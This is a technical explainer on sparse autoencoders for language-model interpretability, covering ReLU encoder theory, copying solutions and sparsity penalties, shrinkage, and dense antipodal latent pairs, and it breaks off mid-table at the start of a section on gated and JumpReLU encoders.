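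If the inputs really are sparse combinations of feature directions, we can ask when a ReLU encoder activates exactly the latents whose features are present. Rangamani, Mukherjee and colleagues (2017), in *Sparse coding and autoencoders*, prove that it does so with high probability under certain assumptions. Let each input be a sum of s_j v_j, where the v_j are m unit vectors and the s_j are the features' strengths. They assume that:

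- The strengths are never negative. Those that are not zero lie between s_min and s_max, have mean s̄, and are independent of one another.
- The directions are nearly orthogonal, so the dot product of any two is at most μ/√d in absolute value.
- At most k features are present at once, and k is so small that k times the largest overlap shrinks towards zero as the dictionary grows.
- Each encoder row w_i is already within a small distance δ of the true direction v_i.

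The proof splits the pre-activation, before the bias, into the latent's own signal and cross-talk from the other features:

w_i·x = (w_i·v_i) s_i + Σ (w_i·v_j) s_j, summed over the other features present.

The overlap w_i·v_i is at least 1 − δ, and each overlap in the sum is at most c = δ + μ/√d. The theorem sets every bias to −2kcs̄.

If feature i is absent, only cross-talk remains. Its average is at most kcs̄, so it would have to reach twice that to activate the latent. The cross-talk is a sum of independent terms, and a standard bound on such sums puts the probability of this at no more than exp(−2ks̄²/(s_max − s_min)²). If feature i is present, its own signal must overcome the bias as well as the worst possible negative cross-talk. This requires

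(1 − δ) s_min > kc(s_max + 2s̄),

which holds under the assumptions once the dictionary is large enough, provided that s_min is not too small compared with s_max.

The probability bound covers one latent at a time and is loose for small k. Rangamani and colleagues drew strengths between 1 and 10 in their simulations, which makes the bound about exp(−0.75k). With 4,096 latents, k must be at least 12 for the bound to guarantee fewer than one false activation per input on average. In their simulations within the theorem's range, only about one or two features were present. They also replaced the factor 2 in the bias with 0.3 so the ReLU layer would recover a large fraction of the support. The proof's bound needs a factor above 1, so the smaller bias relies on real cross-talk being milder than the worst case.

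Too much bias turns off latents that should be active. In one simulation well outside the theorem's range, with 256 latents and about five features present, the loss was flat around the true dictionary. Rangamani and colleagues suspected that the bias, which grows with k, had turned off every latent.

Nguyen, Wong and Hegde (2019), in *Autoencoders Learn Generative Linear Models*, prove a similar theorem that allows a little noise and covers all latents at once. It permits any bias in the range

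−(1 − δ)s_min + s_max δ√k ≤ b ≤ −s_max δ√k.

Cross-talk is at most s_max δ√k. The bias has to be negative enough to cancel that much cross-talk, but not so negative that it silences a weak feature after cross-talk has reduced its signal. This agrees with Konda and colleagues' earlier conclusion that negative biases help ReLUs produce sparse codes. If strengths run from 1 to 2 and δ is 0.05, the bias can be between −0.65 and −0.30 with nine features. The range narrows to between −0.55 and −0.40 with sixteen features, and no suitable bias remains at about 23.

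Nguyen and colleagues also require the overlaps between directions to be at most δ/k, which is too strict for sparse autoencoders trained on language models. With k = 50 features present, no overlap could exceed 0.02, even if δ were as large as 1. But the Welch bound implies that among any 24,576 unit vectors in 768 dimensions, at least one pair must overlap by 0.035 or more.

These conditions guard against the worst case, in which all the cross-talk adds up. A rough calculation for more ordinary conditions uses 24,576 random directions in 768 dimensions as both the features and the encoder rows, and gives every present feature strength 1. With ten features present and a bias of −0.5, practically all the correct latents activate, along with about one false latent in every seven inputs. With fifty present, the same bias lets through about 600 false latents per input. A bias of −0.75 cuts these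 to about 40, but it also silences the latents for about eight of the fifty present features. Training can produce better encoder rows than these, and real features are not random directions, but the trade-off between false and missed latents remains whenever features overlap.

Finding the support is also easier than learning the dictionary. Nguyen and colleagues found no constant bias for which their analysis guaranteed both the right support and convergence to the true directions. A negative bias makes the active values too small, which distorts the weight updates. They therefore shrink the bias toward zero step by step as the encoder rows approach the true directions. When they replaced the ReLU with a function that zeroes small values but passes large ones unchanged, they could leave the bias at zero throughout.

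One test of the shrinking bias used ten ReLU latents on data from ten clusters in 784 dimensions. When the noise was small, the reconstruction error fell to a low level whether training started near the true cluster centres, from principal components or from random weights. But training from principal components or random weights did not find the true centres. Low error therefore did not mean that the autoencoder had found the right directions, even though it had too few latents to copy its input.

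## Why a ReLU alone still permits copying, and what the sparsity penalty adds

An autoencoder with a ReLU can still copy its input exactly if it has enough latents. The ReLU loses information only when a pre-activation is negative. An autoencoder can avoid that loss by keeping every pre-activation positive, or by giving each coordinate two latents, one for positive values and one for negative values.

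### Two exact copies

Suppose no coordinate of any activation vector is below −B, which is true of any finite training set if B is large enough. Use d latents, one per coordinate, and add B to each coordinate before the ReLU. No pre-activation is then negative, so the ReLU changes nothing, and the decoder can subtract B again:

ReLU(x + B) − B = x

The standard model can do this without an encoder bias by setting every entry of b_dec to −B. The latents don't have to be single coordinates either. If W_enc is any invertible matrix and the decoder is its inverse, some b_dec makes every pre-activation positive on bounded data. So all the linear copies from the first section, including the ones made from random numbers, also work with a ReLU.

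Sign splitting works even on unbounded data. It represents each coordinate by two non-negative latents:

x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

The encoder rows are the d axes and their negatives, and so are the decoder columns. For each non-zero coordinate exactly one of the two latents is active, so the code uses 2d latents and about d of them are active on any input. These are the codes for (3, −1, 2), with B = 5:

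| Copy | Code | L0 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large bias | (8, 4, 7) | 3 | 19 |
| Sign splitting | (3, 0, 2, 0, 1, 0) | 3 | 6 |

*Convolutional Neural Networks Analyzed via Convolutional Sparse Coding* (2016) uses the same identity to show that requiring non-negative codes does not reduce expressiveness, because any signal with a signed code over a dictionary D has a non-negative code over D and −D together. The argument holds for dense signed codes as well as sparse ones, so the same construction can also copy the input.

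Half the latents in a sign-splitting code are zero, and in a large dictionary the share is much higher. With d = 768 and 24,576 latents, the copy can leave 23,040 latents permanently unused and activate about 768 of the other 1,536. Only 3% of the dictionary is then active on a typical input, but the code is still a coordinate-by-coordinate copy, so comparing L0 with d is more useful than comparing it with the dictionary size.

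Both copies have zero reconstruction error, so the reconstruction term doesn't favour a sparser code over them, and the ReLU allows zero activations without requiring them.

### What a copy costs

Any L1 penalty, however small, rules out the large-bias copy. If a latent never reaches zero, we can lower it by a constant on every input and adjust the decoder's bias to compensate. The reconstruction stays the same and the penalty falls. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, uses this argument to justify assuming that every latent in an optimal code is zero on at least one input.

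Sign splitting is harder to rule out because its latents already reach zero and their values are much smaller. To illustrate how strong the penalty has to be, suppose d is 768, each coordinate is a standard Gaussian, and every decoder column has length one.

The average absolute value of a standard Gaussian is √(2/π), or about 0.798, so the expected L1 of the sign-splitting copy is 768 × 0.798 ≈ 613. (The large-bias copy would cost about 5,400, since B has to be about 7 to cover a billion vectors.)

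Now suppose a sparse code represents the same vectors with 50 active latents of equal size a, whose columns are nearly orthogonal. Matching the vectors' average squared length of 768 requires 50a² = 768, so a ≈ 3.92 and the L1 is 50 × 3.92 ≈ 196.

Truly Gaussian vectors have no sparse code, but a vector can have one even when each of its coordinates is close to a standard Gaussian. The sum of 50 random unit vectors, each at strength 3.92, is an example.

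The copy uses fifteen times as many latents as the sparse code, but its L1 penalty is only about three times as large because its values are small. L1 is a rather crude substitute for L0 here, since for a fixed squared length, the L1 of k equal latents grows only with the square root of k. At about 489 latents, the sparse code would have the same L1 penalty as the copy.

Real sparse codes don't reconstruct perfectly, which helps the copy. Suppose the 50 latents leave 10% of the variance unexplained. The squared error is then 76.8. The latents carry only 90% of the squared length, so their L1 falls slightly, to √(50 × 691.2) ≈ 186. The losses are:

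- Copy: 0 + 613λ
- Sparse code: 76.8 + 186λ

They are equal at λ = 76.8/(613 − 186) ≈ 0.18. Below that the copy has the lower loss, so a penalty that is too weak brings copying back. The break-even λ depends on how sparse and how accurate the alternative is:

| Variance the sparse code leaves unexplained | 10 active latents | 50 active latents | 200 active latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.015 | 0.018 | 0.034 |
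| 10% | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| 20% | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.59 |

The comparison in this table depends most on how accurately the dictionary fits the data. If it fits well, even a weak penalty gives the copy a higher total loss than the sparse code. Early in training, before the dictionary fits well, the sparse code has a large reconstruction error, and the same penalty may not be enough.

These values of λ apply only to inputs with unit variance. Doubling the inputs multiplies the squared error by four but the L1 penalty by two, so the break-even λ doubles. The values also depend on how the loss is averaged. Bricken and colleagues average the squared error over the entries of the vector but sum the L1 penalty, so λ = 0.18 becomes about 0.00023 for d = 768.

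Dorrell gives the training settings of an open-source autoencoder with 24,576 latents for layer 8 of the smallest GPT-2. Its L1 coefficient was 8 × 10⁻⁵, and its loss averaged the error over the entries and divided it by the length of the centred input. For inputs with unit variance, this is equivalent to λ = 8 × 10⁻⁵ × 768 × √768 ≈ 1.7 in our loss. That is almost three times the largest value in the table, so the penalty seems easily large enough to keep this autoencoder from copying everything.

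The autoencoder may still copy part of its input. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and copying a few strong directions adds little to the L1 penalty. If all the variance in the example lay in 100 equally strong directions, copying them would give an L1 of only about 221, and the break-even against the same 50-latent code would rise to about 2.2. Trained autoencoders do contain sign-split pairs of latents, as the next section describes.

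### The scaling loophole

All these penalty values are for decoder columns of length one. Without that constraint, the autoencoder could shrink its latents and enlarge its columns to compensate. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues point out in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* that this can make the L1 penalty arbitrarily small without changing the reconstruction or the sparsity.

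A ReLU encoder can shrink its latents without changing the reconstruction. Dividing a latent's encoder row and bias by 1,000 divides the latent by 1,000 on every input and leaves its zeros unchanged. Multiplying its decoder column by 1,000 then restores the reconstruction. If we do this to every latent, the copy's sparsity penalty falls from 613λ to 0.613λ and the sparse code's from 186λ to 0.186λ. The copy's penalty is still larger, but the difference no longer matters next to a squared error of 76.8. If the decoder columns are unconstrained, the same rescaling can weaken the penalty for any λ.

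Fixing the column lengths at one closes the loophole. Both copies are still possible, because their columns lie along the axes and already have length one, but they now incur the full sparsity penalty. Bricken and colleagues at first enforced the constraint by resetting every column to length one after each gradient step. This undoes part of each step, but their optimiser, Adam, still includes the undone part in the running averages of past gradients that it uses for later steps. They got a small but real reduction in total loss by removing the part of the gradient parallel to each column before taking the step.

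The alternative is to leave the columns free and weight the penalty by their lengths:

λ Σ ‖c_i‖ z_i, summed over all latents

where c_i is the decoder column of latent i. Halving a latent and doubling its column now leaves the penalty unchanged, so nothing is gained by rescaling. Adly Templeton and colleagues used this form in 2024 and reported better autoencoders.

Dorrell proves that the two versions have the same optimal solutions, apart from the scale of each latent. Any solution of the weighted version can be rescaled so that its columns have length one. This changes neither the error nor the penalty, and it makes the weighted penalty equal to the ordinary one. The improvement that Templeton and colleagues reported must then come from easier optimisation rather than a better objective. Dorrell also shows that penalising the squared column lengths, together with the square of each latent's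 total activity, gives the same solutions once each latent's scale is optimal.

### Why the penalty leads to a ReLU

The ReLU and the L1 penalty are connected, because the solution for the best non-negative code under an L1 penalty contains a ReLU.

Take a single latent. Let u be the value that would reconstruct the input best, and let z be the value we choose. We want to minimise

½(z − u)² + λz, over z ≥ 0

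The derivative is z − u + λ, which is zero at z = u − λ. If u is greater than λ, this point is allowed and is the minimum. If not, the derivative is positive for every z above zero, so the cost rises from the start and the best choice is z = 0. Both cases fit in one formula:

z = max(u − λ, 0) = ReLU(u − λ)

With λ = 1 and u = 3, for example, z = 2 costs 0.5 + 2 = 2.5, whereas the accurate value z = 3 costs 3 and z = 0 costs 4.5. With u = 0.5, the best choice is zero. This is the one-sided soft threshold from the previous section, and the threshold is the penalty itself. (The ½ is there to keep the formula tidy. Without it, as in our standard loss, the threshold is λ/2.)

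If z may also be negative, the solution is the two-sided soft threshold, which *Deeply-Sparse Signal rePresentations (DS²P)* (2018) writes as

ReLU(u − λ) − ReLU(−u − λ)

Without a sparsity penalty (λ = 0), soft thresholding reduces to ReLU(u) − ReLU(−u) = u, so a pair of latents copies u by storing its positive and negative parts separately. As λ increases, both latents become zero when u is close to zero, so the pair no longer copies small values.

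The formula extends to a whole code if the dictionary columns are orthogonal and have length one. The squared error then splits into a separate term for each latent, so the best value for latent i is ReLU(c_i·x − λ). Bowren (2021) derived this in *A Sparse Coding Interpretation of Neural Networks and Theoretical Implications* after accidentally assuming orthogonality. Bowren also notes that the interpretation fails for positive biases and that biases near zero have little effect on sparsity. A bias of +B would correspond to λ = −B, so the large-bias copy behaves as if activity were rewarded.

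At most d columns can be orthogonal, so this exact result never covers an overcomplete dictionary. Dorrell mentions a slightly wider case, in which no two columns have a positive dot product. The sign-splitting copy's dictionary fits this case because any two of its columns are either perpendicular or opposite. A one-pass encoder can therefore compute the best code exactly for the copy's dictionary, but usually not for a dictionary of overlapping features. The resulting errors count against the sparse code when it is compared with the copy.

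### An encoder as one step of sparse coding

The proximal gradient method is a standard way to search for the code in classical sparse coding. It alternates between changing the code slightly to reduce the reconstruction error and adjusting the result to account for the sparsity penalty.

The adjustment is called a proximal operator. It takes a point u and returns the point v that gives the best compromise between staying close to u and having a low penalty r(v):

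prox_r(u) = the v that minimises ½‖v − u‖² + r(v)

If the penalty is λ times the L1 norm and no entry can be negative, the solution for each entry is ReLU(u_i − λ).

Now start the search from a code of all zeros. Let D be the dictionary and b the decoder bias, so that the error to reduce is ½‖x − Dz − b‖². At z = 0 its gradient is −Dᵀ(x − b). A gradient step of size 1 therefore moves the code to Dᵀ(x − b), and the proximal operator turns that into

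z = ReLU(Dᵀ(x − b) − λ)

This has the form of the standard encoder, with encoder matrix Dᵀ, centring bias b, and every entry of b_enc equal to −λ. So a ReLU encoder with a negative bias performs one proximal-gradient step of non-negative sparse coding, started from zero.

*Recklessly Approximate Sparse Coding* (2012) proved this in an attempt to explain why soft-thresholded features worked so well for classification. The proof shows that these features are a crude version of sparse coding, though earlier work had treated the two as competing methods. *Dictionary learning for fast classification based on soft-thresholding* (2014) gives the same derivation.

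Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025) show in *AbsTopK* that the ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK encoders used in sparse autoencoders all take one proximal step from zero, each with a different penalty. A later section covers the encoder they design with this framework, which allows negative latents.

One step can be some way from the final answer. Take the five unit vectors in the plane from the previous section, with input v₁ and λ = 0.1. Repeating the step gives:

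| Step | Latent for v₁ | Latent for each neighbour of v₁ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.77 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0 |

The first step activates both neighbours, because each overlaps with v₁ by 0.309 and the threshold is only 0.1. The later steps turn them off because v₁ already accounts for the input, a kind of explaining away that a one-pass encoder can't do. The code stops changing after step 5.

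Training can make up for some of this by moving the encoder away from Dᵀ. Bricken and colleagues left the two matrices independent and found that latents with similar decoder columns had encoder rows that pointed further apart, which reduced the cross-talk between them. In a replication published alongside their paper, Neel Nanda found a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between the encoder and decoder directions of the same latent. The proximal view therefore explains the encoder's form but not its trained weights.

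The derivation also doesn't explain where the threshold in a standard sparse autoencoder comes from. In the derivation, the same λ sets both the training penalty and the encoder's threshold. In a standard sparse autoencoder, λ appears only in the loss, and the encoder has to learn a suitable bias. Zhu and colleagues treat the ordinary ReLU as the limit in which the encoder's λ goes to zero, and they suggest that this explains why JumpReLU and TopK perform better. This explanation is incomplete because, as they note in their appendix, a learned negative bias can supply the missing threshold.

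### Where shrinkage comes from

In the soft-threshold formula, an active latent has the value u − λ instead of u. The penalty that zeroes small latents therefore also makes the large ones too small, an effect called shrinkage.

The negative bias in the previous section also subtracted a constant, but a longer encoder row could compensate for it at a given strength. With an L1 penalty, compensating would increase the loss. Suppose a feature is present alone at strength s and its decoder column is exactly right. If the latent has value z, our standard loss is (s − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = s − λ/2. Even a perfect encoder would therefore learn to underestimate the feature. Rajamanoharan and colleagues describe this as a balance between the penalty, which pushes the latents down, and the reconstruction error, which pushes them up. They add that the underestimate doesn't necessarily make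 the latents any sparser.

The penalty comparison can now include shrinkage. Both codes use the latent values that minimize reconstruction error plus the penalty, and the sparse code still can't explain 10% of the variance. Without shrinkage, an active latent in the sparse code would be 3.72.

| λ | Loss of the copy | Active latents in the copy | Loss of the sparse code | Value of each sparse latent |
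|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 30 | 753 | 86 | 3.69 |
| 0.2 | 115 | 707 | 113 | 3.62 |
| 1 | 446 | 474 | 250 | 3.22 |
| 1.7 | 608 | 304 | 357 | 2.87 |

Shrinkage raises the break-even λ only slightly, from 0.18 to about 0.20. At that value, the sparse latents shrink by less than 3%. At λ = 1.7, the value from the GPT-2 autoencoder, the copy has a much higher loss than the sparse code, but the sparse latents shrink by 23%. A feature with a strength below 0.85 would disappear altogether.

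So in this example, a moderate penalty could rule out the copy with little shrinkage. But researchers often choose a larger λ to get a lower L0, which also increases the shrinkage.

Dorrell's measurements on the GPT-2 autoencoder agree closely with the theory. If an active latent has its best value, the remaining reconstruction error along its decoder column should be exactly λ/2 in our loss. The predicted value was 2.32 in the original units of the activations. The measured median was 2.38, and 90% of the latents fell between 2.07 and 2.70. This close match is a little surprising, because the prediction assumes an ideal code and the encoder computes its code in one pass.

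Rajamanoharan and colleagues measured the effect on whole reconstructions with a ratio that is 1 when the reconstructions' size is unbiased and below 1 when they are too small. For standard autoencoders trained on a one-layer language model, the ratio was below 1 and fell further as λ increased. They found the same pattern on Pythia-2.8B, a larger model.

Multiplying the latents by a correction factor after training does not always fully fix this, because the penalty also affects which encoder and decoder directions the autoencoder learns, and rescaling does not change those. Gated and JumpReLU encoders, covered later, deal with the problem during training.

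## Where copying survives: dense latents in trained autoencoders

Copying the whole input adds a large L1 penalty to the loss, but copying a few strong directions adds little. Trained autoencoders contain latents that look like these partial copies. If 100 of 16,384 latents are active on each token, the average latent is active on 0.6% of tokens, but a small group of latents are each active on 10% to 50% of tokens. Researchers usually call a latent dense if it is active on more than 10% of tokens.

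Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, studied dense latents in Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 language models. They focused on Gemma 2 2B and on autoencoders with about 16,000 latents per layer. These have JumpReLU encoders, which leave values above a learned threshold unchanged and set the rest to zero. The researchers also trained some autoencoders with TopK encoders, which keep only the k largest pre-activations.

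Dense latents are few, but they activate often. In the autoencoder for layer 25, the model's last, 21 dense latents with a shared function make up 20% of all dense latents. That implies a total of about 105, or 0.6% of the dictionary. Since each is active on more than a tenth of tokens, an average of more than ten are active per token.

### Antipodal pairs

Many dense latents come in twos, with nearly opposite encoder rows and nearly opposite decoder columns. Sun and colleagues measured this with an antipodality score. For latent i, with encoder row w_i and decoder column c_i, the score is

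s_i = max over j ≠ i of sim(w_i, w_j) · sim(c_i, c_j)

where sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. If two latents have an encoder similarity of −0.97 and a decoder similarity of −0.98, the product is 0.95. If only their encoder rows are opposite and their decoder columns are perpendicular, the product is zero.

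Two nearly identical latents would also score close to 1, because the product of two positive similarities is positive. But Sun and colleagues found that scores near 1 occurred only when both similarities were close to −1.

The score rises strongly with density. Most dense latents score above 0.9, especially those active on more than 30% of tokens. The same trend appeared in a JumpReLU autoencoder for layer 16 and in TopK autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B and the smallest GPT-2, so it doesn't depend on one model or one activation function. The workshop paper *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* also reports that the two members of a pair are never active on the same token.

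An antipodal pair is sign splitting along one line. If one latent has the unit vector v as its encoder row and decoder column, the other has −v for both, and neither has a bias, together they reproduce the input's component along v exactly. The pair copies only that component, and the rest of the code stays sparse.

### Why two latents, and why opposite ones

Dorrell worked out the best code for an input that is a single number x. Decoder columns have length one, so each column is either +1 or −1. The code never needs more than one latent for each sign, because two latents with the same column affect the loss only through their sum, and we can move all their activity into one of them without changing the reconstruction or the L1 penalty.

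A small cluster of very large values doesn't need its own latent, though Dorrell had suspected it might. The extra latent would have the same column as the existing one and would lower neither the error nor the penalty.

The two latents should also never be active together. If they were, we could subtract the smaller value from both, which leaves the reconstruction unchanged and lowers the penalty. With b as the decoder bias, the reconstruction is x̂ = b + z₊ − z₋, and the best values under our standard loss are

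z₊ = ReLU(x − b − λ/2)

z₋ = ReLU(b − x − λ/2)

(Dorrell writes the penalty with 2λ, so the threshold there is λ.) These are the soft thresholds from the previous section, one on either side of b, and a standard encoder can compute them exactly.

Training also chooses b. Shrinkage leaves an error of +λ/2 whenever the positive latent is active and −λ/2 whenever the negative one is, and at the best b these errors average zero. If x varies continuously and λ is small, few inputs fall between the two thresholds, so the errors average zero only if the two latents are active about equally often. That places b at the median of x and makes each latent active on just under half of the inputs. Dorrell points out that this fits the observed densities, which reach at most about 50%.

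Some quantities need only one latent. Suppose x equals its minimum on a share q of the inputs, and only the positive latent exists. It is active on the other inputs and leaves an error of λ/2 on each. For the errors to average zero, the inputs at the minimum must have an error of

−(λ/2)(1 − q)/q

A negative latent lowers the loss only if this error is larger than λ/2 in size, which happens when q is below one half. So for small λ, a quantity gets one latent if it sits at its minimum more than half the time, one latent pointing downward if it sits at its maximum more than half the time, and two latents otherwise.

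The rule can give odd results for a quantity that is absent fairly often. Suppose x is 0 on 40% of inputs, 2 on 30% and 4 on 30%, and λ is very small:

| Code | Average L1 | Share of inputs with an active latent |
|---|---|---|
| One latent, measuring upward from 0 | 1.8 | 60% |
| A pair, measuring from the median, 2 | 1.4 | 70% |

The pair has the lower L1 penalty even though it is active more often. The negative latent activates when the quantity is absent, and neither latent activates when a moderate amount is present. Someone who interprets the negative latent as a separate feature would be naming the quantity's absence.

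Dorrell tested the derivation by using gradient descent to optimise the values of ten non-negative latents encoding a scalar. Only two latents were active at the end, and they matched the formulas. Other solutions would have been equally good, such as one that shares the positive half among several latents, and Dorrell doesn't know why the optimisation found the simplest.

### How complete the local copy is

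With a penalty that isn't tiny, the pair misses values close to b and shrinks the rest. How much it misses depends on how strongly the input varies along the line. If the coordinate is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the threshold is λ/2, the formulas give:

| σ as a multiple of the threshold | Share of inputs that activate each latent | Variance the pair leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|
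| 0.5 | 2% | 92% |
| 1 | 16% | 52% |
| 2 | 31% | 19% |
| 5 | 42% | 4% |
| 10 | 46% | 1% |

In this simple model, a latent becomes dense once σ reaches about 0.8 times the threshold, and active on more than 30% of inputs once σ reaches about 1.9 times. A density close to 50% is therefore a sign of a nearly complete copy.

Sun and colleagues measured the pairs in autoencoders with JumpReLU and TopK encoders and no L1 penalty, so Dorrell's derivation doesn't cover those autoencoders directly. But a penalty on the number of active latents also favours pairs, as a second Gaussian example shows. Suppose σ is 1 and the autoencoder may represent the coordinate on 62% of inputs, without shrinkage. A pair can skip the 38% of values that lie within 0.5 of zero, which loses only 3% of the variance because those values are small. A single upward latent has to skip the lowest 38% of values and give them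 all the same reconstruction, which loses about 12% even if that reconstruction is their average.

### Removing the dense subspace

A pair forms because the code is non-negative, but the calculations above assume that the input varies along the line on most tokens. Sun and colleagues tested whether real activations contain such directions or training creates dense latents even without them.

Researchers trained a TopK autoencoder on activations from layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, using one billion tokens of web text, and identified the subspace spanned by its dense latents. They then removed this subspace from the activations and trained a new autoencoder on what was left, which learned almost no dense latents. As a control, they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents, and the new autoencoder still learned dense latents. The results were the same for autoencoders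 with 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

The autoencoder didn't make new dense latents after the deletion, so training doesn't produce them in all data. Longer training doesn't get rid of them, as their number stayed stable after about the first 100,000 steps.

The experiment does not show what the deleted subspace contained. Suppose 200 unrelated features each appear on 5% of tokens and each has a small component along v. Only about one token in 28,500 has none of them, so the coordinate along v is non-zero almost everywhere even though no single feature is dense. An autoencoder with too few latents to represent all 200 separately could lower its error by using a pair of latents to copy their sum. Deleting v would remove that pair, just as it would remove a pair for a truly dense feature. Sun and colleagues suspect that some dense latents are noisy sums of sparse features, and they consider telling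 the two cases apart an open problem.

The share of dense latents is stable from layer 5 to layer 23 and rises in the last two layers. Many of the dense latents at layer 25 are of kinds specific to the end of the model, so the result may not fully apply to earlier layers.

### What dense latents respond to

If dense latents encode something the model uses, it should be possible to say what. Sun and colleagues sorted them into six classes with automated tests:

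| Class | Test | Where they mostly occur |
|---|---|---|
| Position | The rank correlation with the distance from the last full stop, the last line break or the start of the text is above 0.4 in size | Sentence and paragraph position before layer 10, position in the whole text throughout |
| Context | Steering moves the model's text towards the right topic in over 75% of the cases where it changes the topic | Middle layers |
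| Entropy regulation | Over 20% of the encoder row lies in directions that barely affect the choice of next token | Last layers |
| Initial letter | At least 90 of the 100 tokens it promotes or suppresses most start with the same character | Last layer |
| Meaningful words | Whether a token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb predicts activity well | Early layers |
| Principal component | The cosine similarity with the direction of greatest variance is above 0.75 | One pair in a typical layer |

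Position is plausibly a truly dense signal, because every token has a position. The paragraph latents did not respond to line breaks that the researchers inserted for formatting, so they seem to follow real paragraph boundaries. For each of these latents, Sun and colleagues correlated position with the projection of the activation vector onto the decoder column. They ignored the latent's own threshold because they assumed that the whole line along that column carries the information, which treats the line as the natural unit and the two latents as its halves.

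The entropy class has the best causal evidence. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its prediction over possible next tokens. The unembedding matrix, which turns the final activation vector into a score for each token, maps some directions almost to zero, even though activation vectors are large along them. About 0.4% of the latents at layer 25 have much of their encoder row in the ten directions mapped closest to zero. Three quarters of these latents are dense, and those dense latents make up 40% of all the dense latents in that layer.

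A direction with little direct effect on any token's score can still change the prediction, because the model rescales each activation vector to a standard size before computing the scores. If the vector has a large component in such a direction, rescaling shrinks the other components, which flattens the prediction. When Sun and colleagues removed the direction of one antipodal pair, the model's predictions became more concentrated. The effect was substantially smaller when they held the rescaling fixed, as expected if rescaling causes it. Removing some other directions in the same class had a negligible effect on the entropy of the predictions.

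The letter latents are easier to interpret. One, active on 16% of tokens, strongly affects tokens such as "ri", "rb" and "RS", and 98 of the 100 tokens it affects most start with R. It relates to the first letter of the next token, whereas earlier work found latents for the first letter of the current token. Only 21 of the 114 letter latents at layer 25 are dense. Narrower ones, for beginnings such as "br", are active on less than 1% of tokens.

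The context class is harder to judge. Within one document, the two latents of a pair can divide the text by subject. One layer-12 pair separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one document, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues steered the model by adding one latent's direction or the other's while it continued a text, then used a second language model to judge which latent's examples the continuation resembled. For the eleven pairs that did best, the result was undecided in 2% to 5% of cases when the examples came from the same document, and in 53% to 80% when they came from other documents.

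Sun and colleagues suggest that these directions work like registers, storage slots that the model fills with whatever the current text is about, though they say they can't rule out a general property too abstract to describe. A copied sum of sparse features might behave similarly. A single document contains only a few of the 200 features in the example above, so the sign of the sum would depend on those few in one document and on a different few in another.

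The principal component class only partly supports the idea that autoencoders copy whatever varies most. One pair of latents reproduces most of the direction of greatest variance, and in layer 12 it persisted when L0 and dictionary size changed. But most dense latents have only a small projection onto even the top five principal components, although Sun and colleagues had thought they might simply reconstruct the top few. Together, the six classes cover less than half of the dense latents.

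### Artefact, signal or both

Dense latents can be seen as an artefact of forcing a sparse, non-negative code onto data that is neither, or as an accurate representation of dense signals in the network. These views conflict less than they seem to, because non-negativity explains why the latents come in pairs, while the network's activations explain why they are dense.

A signed code directly tests the first half. Dorrell cites Sun and colleagues for the finding that the pairs disappear when the activation function selects latents by absolute value and lets them be negative, the rule that Zhu and colleagues also use in AbsTopK. One latent can then represent both directions along the line, which saves a dictionary entry. The dense signal remains, because that latent would be active wherever either member of the pair had been. A pair with 31% density on each side would become one latent with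 62% density.

The subspace that dense latents span is more trustworthy than their individual directions. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* reports that autoencoders trained from different random starting weights find the same dense subspace but different latents within it. The linear copy has the same ambiguity on a larger scale. When several latents are active on nearly every token, we can often replace them with mixtures of themselves and lose little reconstruction quality or sparsity. Sun and colleagues therefore warn that dense latents may span the model's true dense features without aligning with any of them. They found a likely example in their own data, where latents that track sentences were hard to separate from latents that track paragraphs.

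Density can also come from a mismatch between an autoencoder and its data. Dorrell applied the layer-8 GPT-2 autoencoder from the previous section to other layers. At layer 8, one latent was active on 6% to 38% of tokens at each of the first 40 positions of a text, and almost never at later positions. At layer 6, it was active on all of those early tokens. Another latent was active on 1% to 3% of tokens at layer 8 and on 84% to 99% at layer 10. The autoencoder's weights were the same throughout, so the change came from the activations, which had moved across the latents' fixed boundaries.

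New kinds of text can have the same effect. When Dorrell ran the autoencoder on computer code, a group of latents that mostly respond to formatting in web text were active largely on blank space, and one was active on essentially every space used for indentation. A latent that is dense on code may be sparse on the autoencoder's training text, so a density figure is hard to interpret without knowing what text it was measured on.

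### Penalising dense latents

Some researchers try to train dense latents away, as in a 2025 study by Senthooran Rajamanoharan, Callum McDougall and Lewis Smith on removing high-frequency latents from JumpReLU autoencoders. Sun and colleagues defend dense latents, and they name this study when presenting their results as a challenge to that approach. Rajamanoharan also co-wrote their paper.

The Gaussian line gives a rough idea of how much variance a ban on dense latents could leave unexplained if the dense signal is real. If no latent may be active on more than 10% of inputs, a JumpReLU pair can represent only values more than 1.28 standard deviations from the mean, which leaves 35% of the variance along that line unexplained. Adding latents that read the same line doesn't help, because each is active on every value beyond its threshold, so its threshold must also be at least 1.28 standard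 deviations from the mean.

The missing 35% could end up in the reconstruction error. It could also spread into sparse latents for other features, whose decoder columns would each take on a little of the average dense signal that accompanies them. The average density would then fall, but the remaining latents would be slightly less pure. If the dense latent was only a sum of sparse features, however, a penalty might push the autoencoder to represent those features separately, as the researchers wanted.

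Sun and colleagues instead propose reserving part of the autoencoder for dense subspaces. At layer 25 that part could be small, because the roughly 105 dense latents span at most that many of the activation vector's 2,304 dimensions, and fewer if some of them come in pairs.

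## Gated and JumpReLU encoders: separating selection from size

A ReLU latent does two jobs. Whether it is zero or positive tells us if a feature is present, and its value tells us how strong the feature is. A bias that improves the first job spoils the second. Suppose a feature appears at strengths 2, 3 and 4, and that when it is absent, cross-talk from other features can still raise the latent's pre-activation to 1. Four possible encoders give these values:

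| Encoder | Absent, cross-talk of 1 | Strength 2 | Strength 3 | Strength 4 |
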